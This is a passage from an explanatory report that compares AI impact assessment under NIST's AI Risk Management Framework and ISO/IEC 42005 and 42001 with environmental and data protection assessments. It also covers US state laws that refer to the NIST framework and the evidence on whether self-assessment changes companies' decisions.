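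Taken literally, the order would change little in version 1.0, which contains neither "misinformation" nor "climate change". The phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion" appears in GOVERN 3 and in an appendix that lists experts in that field among the people who help design AI systems. The order may matter more for the separate Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which discusses misinformation.

NIST could also read the order broadly. The wording most exposed would then probably be:

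- MAP 1.2, which asks that the people who establish the context "reflect demographic diversity"
- GOVERN 3.1, which asks for a diverse team to inform decisions
- MAP 1.1, which includes impacts on the planet
- MEASURE 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and managing models

This list is an inference from the current text, and NIST hasn't said which passages it will change. Even a broad edit could leave MAP 3.2 and 5.1 intact, in which case organisations would still examine costs and estimate impacts. The larger loss would be the diversity of the team doing this work, because people with similar backgrounds may not think of some of the harms.

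NIST does not appear to have published a revised AI RMF by early December 2026. In slides dated 27 March, NIST (2026) listed the revision among its future products, and in June its website still described the framework as under revision. The agency has since begun to write "super intelligence" (SI) where it used to write "AI". Its main AI topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), although on 30 September 2026 the page still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name. A bulletin of 9 November from NIST (2026) announced a draft report on attacks against "SI systems", where the report's 2025 edition had used "AI". The revised framework may therefore appear under a new title.

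### How a voluntary framework gains force

A new title could matter in law, because some US state statutes refer to the framework. These statutes usually give a company some protection if it follows the AI RMF, but don't require it to. Colorado's AI Act, as signed in May 2024, gave a company a defence if it found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of the AI RMF or an equivalent framework. The act also required deployers of high-risk systems to have risk management programmes, and named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging them. Colorado later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and a company should check the current law before relying on the defence.

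Texas passed a narrower law in June 2025, effective 1 January 2026. As signed, it protects a defendant that discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. This law is also worth checking for amendments. Virginia probably has no such rule, since its governor vetoed the state's bill on high-risk AI in March 2025, but a web guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, lists it among the states that do.

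Defences of this kind are hard to apply to a framework whose users may choose which parts to follow. A court would have to decide whether a company that skipped MAP 5 had "complied", and NIST sets no minimum standard for compliance. Where a state's law refers to the latest version of the framework, NIST can also change what the defence depends on without a vote in that state's legislature. If NIST removed a subcategory, a company could presumably stop following it and keep the defence.

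"Profiles" can make the framework more specific by adapting it to a sector, a technology or a use, such as NIST's example of hiring. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. NIST says the profile will point operators to specific risk management practices. Profiles are voluntary, but a regulator or customer can check a specific practice more easily than a general outcome.

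Banks may also feel pressure from their supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of "Super Intelligence" in areas such as credit decisions and fraud detection. OCC (2026) covers subjects including a defined purpose and permitted use, risk classification, and risks from vendors. These overlap with MAP 1, MAP 4 and MAP 5, so a bank that has mapped its systems should already be able to answer many of an examiner's questions.

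## What do the standards keep from environmental and data protection assessments, and what do they drop?

The table covers only what each procedure itself provides. A regulator can ban an unlawful AI tool under other law even if the company followed every recommendation in ISO/IEC 42005.

| | EIA | DPIA | ISO/IEC 42005 with 42001 | NIST's Map function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to assess | US: the federal agency. EU: the directive's list, or the member state | The controller, within Article 35 and the regulators' lists | The organisation | The organisation |
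| Duty to study alternatives | US: yes, including doing nothing. EU: the developer describes the reasonable ones it studied | None by name, but the necessity test covers using less data | None in clause 6.1.4 of 42001, and no heading for it in 42005 | None. The Playbook suggests it, and MANAGE 2.1 covers alternatives without AI |
| Who has a say | The public and expert agencies | The data protection officer, if there is one, and the people concerned "where appropriate" | Interested parties that the organisation selects | "Relevant AI actors" (MAP 5.2) |
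| What the public can read | The report | Nothing, unless the controller publishes it | Nothing, unless the organisation publishes it | Nothing, unless the organisation publishes it |
| Outside review | Public authorities and courts | The regulator, if a high risk remains | An auditor of the management system, if the organisation wants a certificate | None required |
| Who can stop the project | The public authority, or a court if the procedure was faulty | The controller or the regulator | The organisation's management | The organisation's executives |
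| Follow-up | EU: monitoring of significant harm where appropriate. US: no general duty in NEPA | Review when the risk changes | New assessments at planned intervals or when the organisation proposes significant changes | Continued mapping as the system and its context change |

### What the standards keep

The standards keep much the same order of work as environmental and data protection assessments. Under the ISO guidance, an organisation screens its systems, sets the scope of the assessment, writes down the likely effects before it acts, and reassesses when something changes. In the NIST framework, the Map function also comes before a decision on whether to proceed.

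Screening out most systems would be consistent with environmental practice. In *National Environmental Policy Act*, the US Government Accountability Office (2014) cited an official estimate that about 95% of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were full impact statements. But US agencies publish lists of excluded categories, so a resident can argue that a project doesn't belong in one. A company that follows the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 need only show its screening criteria to interested parties "where appropriate".

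Scoping has become more private too. ISO/IEC recommend that a company consider interested parties' expectations when it sets the scope, but unlike a US agency, the company can do this without asking them.

Reassessment is the only step where the standards go further than NEPA. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 lists even a change in customers' expectations or in the company's own policies as a reason to consider a new assessment. This suits AI because a vendor can change a model overnight, while a project such as a motorway changes little after it is built.

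### What they weaken or drop

The ISO documents drop the duty to compare alternatives, which is a serious loss because an impact is a difference between two situations. In the CV-screening example, the employer could judge the tool's effect only by comparing its results with the recruiters' earlier decisions. An environmental assessment under NEPA would have to include that comparison, as the option of doing nothing, but an employer can meet clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 without it. The NIST framework does better because MANAGE 2.1 includes "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods", although that subcategory is optional.

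The standards keep consultation but weaken it. CMS describe consulting affected people, including vulnerable groups, as a feature of a good assessment under ISO/IEC 42005. But ISO/IEC 42005 is only guidance, and clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention consultation. According to NIST, engagement with outsiders may vary with the system's risk level, the make-up of the internal team and the organisation's policies. Under MEASURE 1.3, the organisation consults affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation that tolerates more risk to other people can consult them less.

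The biggest change is who makes the decision. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), which compares impact assessments in five fields, describes an environmental case from 2014 in which the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. Anadarko hired a consultancy, which compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The federal Bureau of Land Management published the assessment and took public comments before it issued the permit.

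Anadarko paid for its own assessment, so the environmental procedure relies on an outside authority that can question the work and refuse the permit, rather than on a neutral author. A company following ISO/IEC 42005 could hire a consultancy to do an equally good study, but the company's managers would decide what to do about the findings and could keep the study to themselves.

The GDPR had already dropped much of this publicity. Data & Society point out that a company can withhold a DPIA that makes it look bad. Privacy assessments can be public, however. US law requires federal agencies to publish theirs, though the technical language can make them hard for lay readers to follow. The AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal for public agencies also kept more of the environmental model. According to the Social Science Research Council, the public could have reviewed a system under this proposal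 before the agency signed any agreement to acquire it.

The ISO process is therefore closer to a DPIA than to an EIA, but a regulator oversees DPIAs and not the ISO process. In that respect, the ISO process may be most similar to a human rights impact assessment, which a company typically commissions voluntarily before deciding for itself which harms to address. Nike carried one out after allegations of child labour in its supply chain.

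Keeping assessments private is hard to reconcile with one aim of ISO/IEC 42005. The standard says in its introduction that organisations can act "to assure affected interested parties" that they have considered the impacts appropriately. A job applicant who can't read the assessment has to trust the employer's claim to have done so.

### What they add

The standards cover cases that a DPIA does not. An AI system that routes lorries through a residential street may use no personal data, in which case the GDPR would not require a DPIA, even if the residents get more noise and dirtier air. Under ISO/IEC 42005, the operator should consider those residents as a group. The operator should also consider effects on society, such as job losses, that are hard to describe as a risk to any one person's data rights.

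The standards also make benefits a regular part of the record. This is new mainly compared with the data protection impact assessment, because environmental reports in the EU already cover both positive and negative effects. Recording benefits makes the decision easier to follow, but it also makes it easier for a company to justify harm to other people by pointing to its own savings.

Foreseeable misuse is a useful addition because many AI tools are easy to repurpose. The headings of ISO/IEC 42005 separate failures and misuse from the system's general benefits and harms. Data & Society explain why studying errors alone would be too narrow. An accuracy test would catch facial recognition matching the wrong person, which can lead to a wrongful arrest, but it would not catch the way the technology can discourage people from joining a protest when it works exactly as designed.

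The AI RMF also covers complaints after launch, in its Measure and Manage functions. Under MEASURE 3.3, the organisation sets up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and under MANAGE 4.3 it tells affected communities about incidents and errors. These steps could partly make up for the lack of consultation beforehand. A rejected applicant could supply facts that the employer didn't think to look for, if the applicant knows that a tool was involved.

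### The criticism of self-assessment

Critics fear that organisations will produce documents and carry on as before. Data & Society base their version of this criticism on the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an "actor" has to explain its conduct to a "forum" that can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In an environmental impact assessment, the developer is the actor and the permitting authority is the forum. A company that assesses its own AI system and approves the result fills both roles. Data & Society accept that voluntary commitments have important effects, but argue that they don't amount to accountability.

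They also warn about rules that require companies to demonstrate compliance but let them choose how. The companies then define what counts as an adequate assessment, and may settle for a checklist. The ISO standards give a company many such choices, including which systems to assess, where to set the thresholds and who signs off. The warning also applies to state laws that offer a legal defence to companies following the AI RMF, because a court could come to accept whatever most companies already do.

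The legal scholar Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, explains why even a legal duty might not prevent this. Only the people who build a system know enough to assess it, so they will always have some discretion, and their company's desire to make a profit and avoid liability will influence how they use that discretion. For example, an employer that calculates how many more women would have passed at the men's rate creates evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. The employer takes less legal risk by writing a vague sentence about "possible differences between groups", which is less useful to everyone else.

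Hiring an outsider may not solve the problem. Selbst expects professional assessors to depend on the industry for their income and to want a reputation for being friendly to the companies they assess. Certification auditors have a similar conflict of interest, since the companies they audit pay them. *Impact Matters!* offers a different model, in which researchers, campaign groups or public bodies audit a system from outside and present the ratings in a form the public can debate. Such an audit still needs the developer's cooperation, because the auditors get much of their information from interviews. The audit also takes place after deployment, when changes cost more.

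### The case for internal assessment

Defenders of internal assessment can argue from the same facts about what developers know. If only the developers understand a system well enough to predict its effects, the assessment has to involve them, and it will do most good while they can still change the design easily. An internal team can object to a choice of training data in the week someone proposes it, while an outside authority usually sees a plan that is already fairly complete.

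Data & Society lists assessing too early as one way an impact assessment can fail, because the team may not yet have settled important features of the system. An organization that runs its own assessment can repeat it later, which would be harder for an authority that issues a single permit.

Voluntary standards can also be available sooner than law. Companies can already use ISO/IEC 42001, even in countries with no AI law, whereas most of the EU's high-risk duties do not yet apply. This doesn't show that companies use the standards well. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (Sankaran, 2025) compares other ISO standards on AI with the rules in the EU, Colorado and China. Sankaran is more pessimistic, arguing that voluntary standards fall short where enforcement is weak, and recommends mandatory risk audits. The study examines only texts, so it can't show how companies behave.

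Selbst defends impact assessments on the grounds that, even if companies do little to reduce harm at first, they will leave records of their decisions and tests that policymakers can learn from. That benefit doesn't require full compliance, and the habit of documenting could gradually change the industry's culture.

This defence is weaker for the voluntary standards than for the legal duty that Selbst had in mind. A law can make companies send their records to a regulator. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company keeps its records but doesn't have to send them anywhere, so policymakers learn little unless an investigation or a lawsuit reveals them. The defence would be much stronger if companies published even short summaries.

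### Do assessments change decisions?

Jay, Jones and colleagues (2007), in *Environmental impact assessment*, reviewed several decades of experience with EIAs and concluded that their influence on development decisions was fairly limited. An EIA tends to produce modest adjustments to a project and rarely stops it. EIAs involve public comment and an outside decision-maker, so an internal process might achieve less. But modest adjustments can matter to the people affected, and a study that counts only refused permits would miss them, along with projects that developers improved or dropped before they applied.

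There seems to be no reliable figure for how often DPIAs change or stop the processing they assess. One is hard to produce because researchers can't find the DPIAs that organizations keep secret. Still, a DPIA can affect a widely used product. In 2018 the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security published one on Microsoft Office that identified high risks in the diagnostic data the software sent to Microsoft. The company agreed to changes, and in 2019 it offered new privacy terms to its commercial customers worldwide. But the Dutch government was a large customer and published its findings, so a small firm with a private DPIA couldn't expect the same response.

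A legal duty doesn't guarantee that anyone does the assessment. Selbst notes doubts about how often Canada's federal departments complete their compulsory algorithmic assessments, citing a 2021 news report that the defence department had skirted the rules.

The closest precedent for ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems. An organisation can obtain a certificate for ISO 14001 too, and the certificate likewise covers how the organisation manages its effects, with no set limit on the effects themselves. Two large studies reached different results:

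- Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, analysed more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, after adjustments for past emissions, past compliance and the fact that facilities choose whether to join.
- Blackman (2012), in *Does eco-certification boost regulatory compliance in developing countries?*, used data on more than 80,000 Mexican facilities and compared certified plants with similar uncertified ones. The study did not find that certification led to a large, lasting improvement in compliance.

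The studies measured different outcomes in different countries, so they don't directly contradict each other. Their results may differ because certification works better where regulators are already watching and companies have to report their pollution. Neither study assigned certificates at random, so better managers may also account for some of the US result.

The precedent is only partly encouraging, because pollution is much easier to measure than most harms from AI. US factories report many of their toxic releases to the government every year, and researchers can compare the figures across sites. There is no similar public record of the applicants whom a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects, so researchers would find it hard to tell whether ISO/IEC 42001 worked as well as ISO 14001 did in the US.

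Research on AI impact assessments has so far dealt mostly with documents. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl and colleagues (2023) identified 38 assessment schemes from an initial 181 documents. They compared their purposes, scope, methods and transparency, and found some convergence but no full agreement on content or implementation. They concluded that such assessments are best understood as a way to stimulate reflection and discussion. The review came out before either ISO standard and did not measure whether the assessments reduced harm from AI systems.

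No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed assessments made under ISO/IEC 42005, ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's Map function and measured whether they changed the systems assessed. This is partly because ISO/IEC 42005 is only about 18 months old, but time alone won't produce such studies if companies keep the assessments private.

Researchers would need a company's plans from before the assessment to see which changes the assessment led to and which the company would have made anyway. They would also need results from after launch. For the CV tool, they would need to find out whether the employer changed the model, the pass mark or the human checks because of what the assessment found, and whether fewer qualified women lost their chance of an interview.
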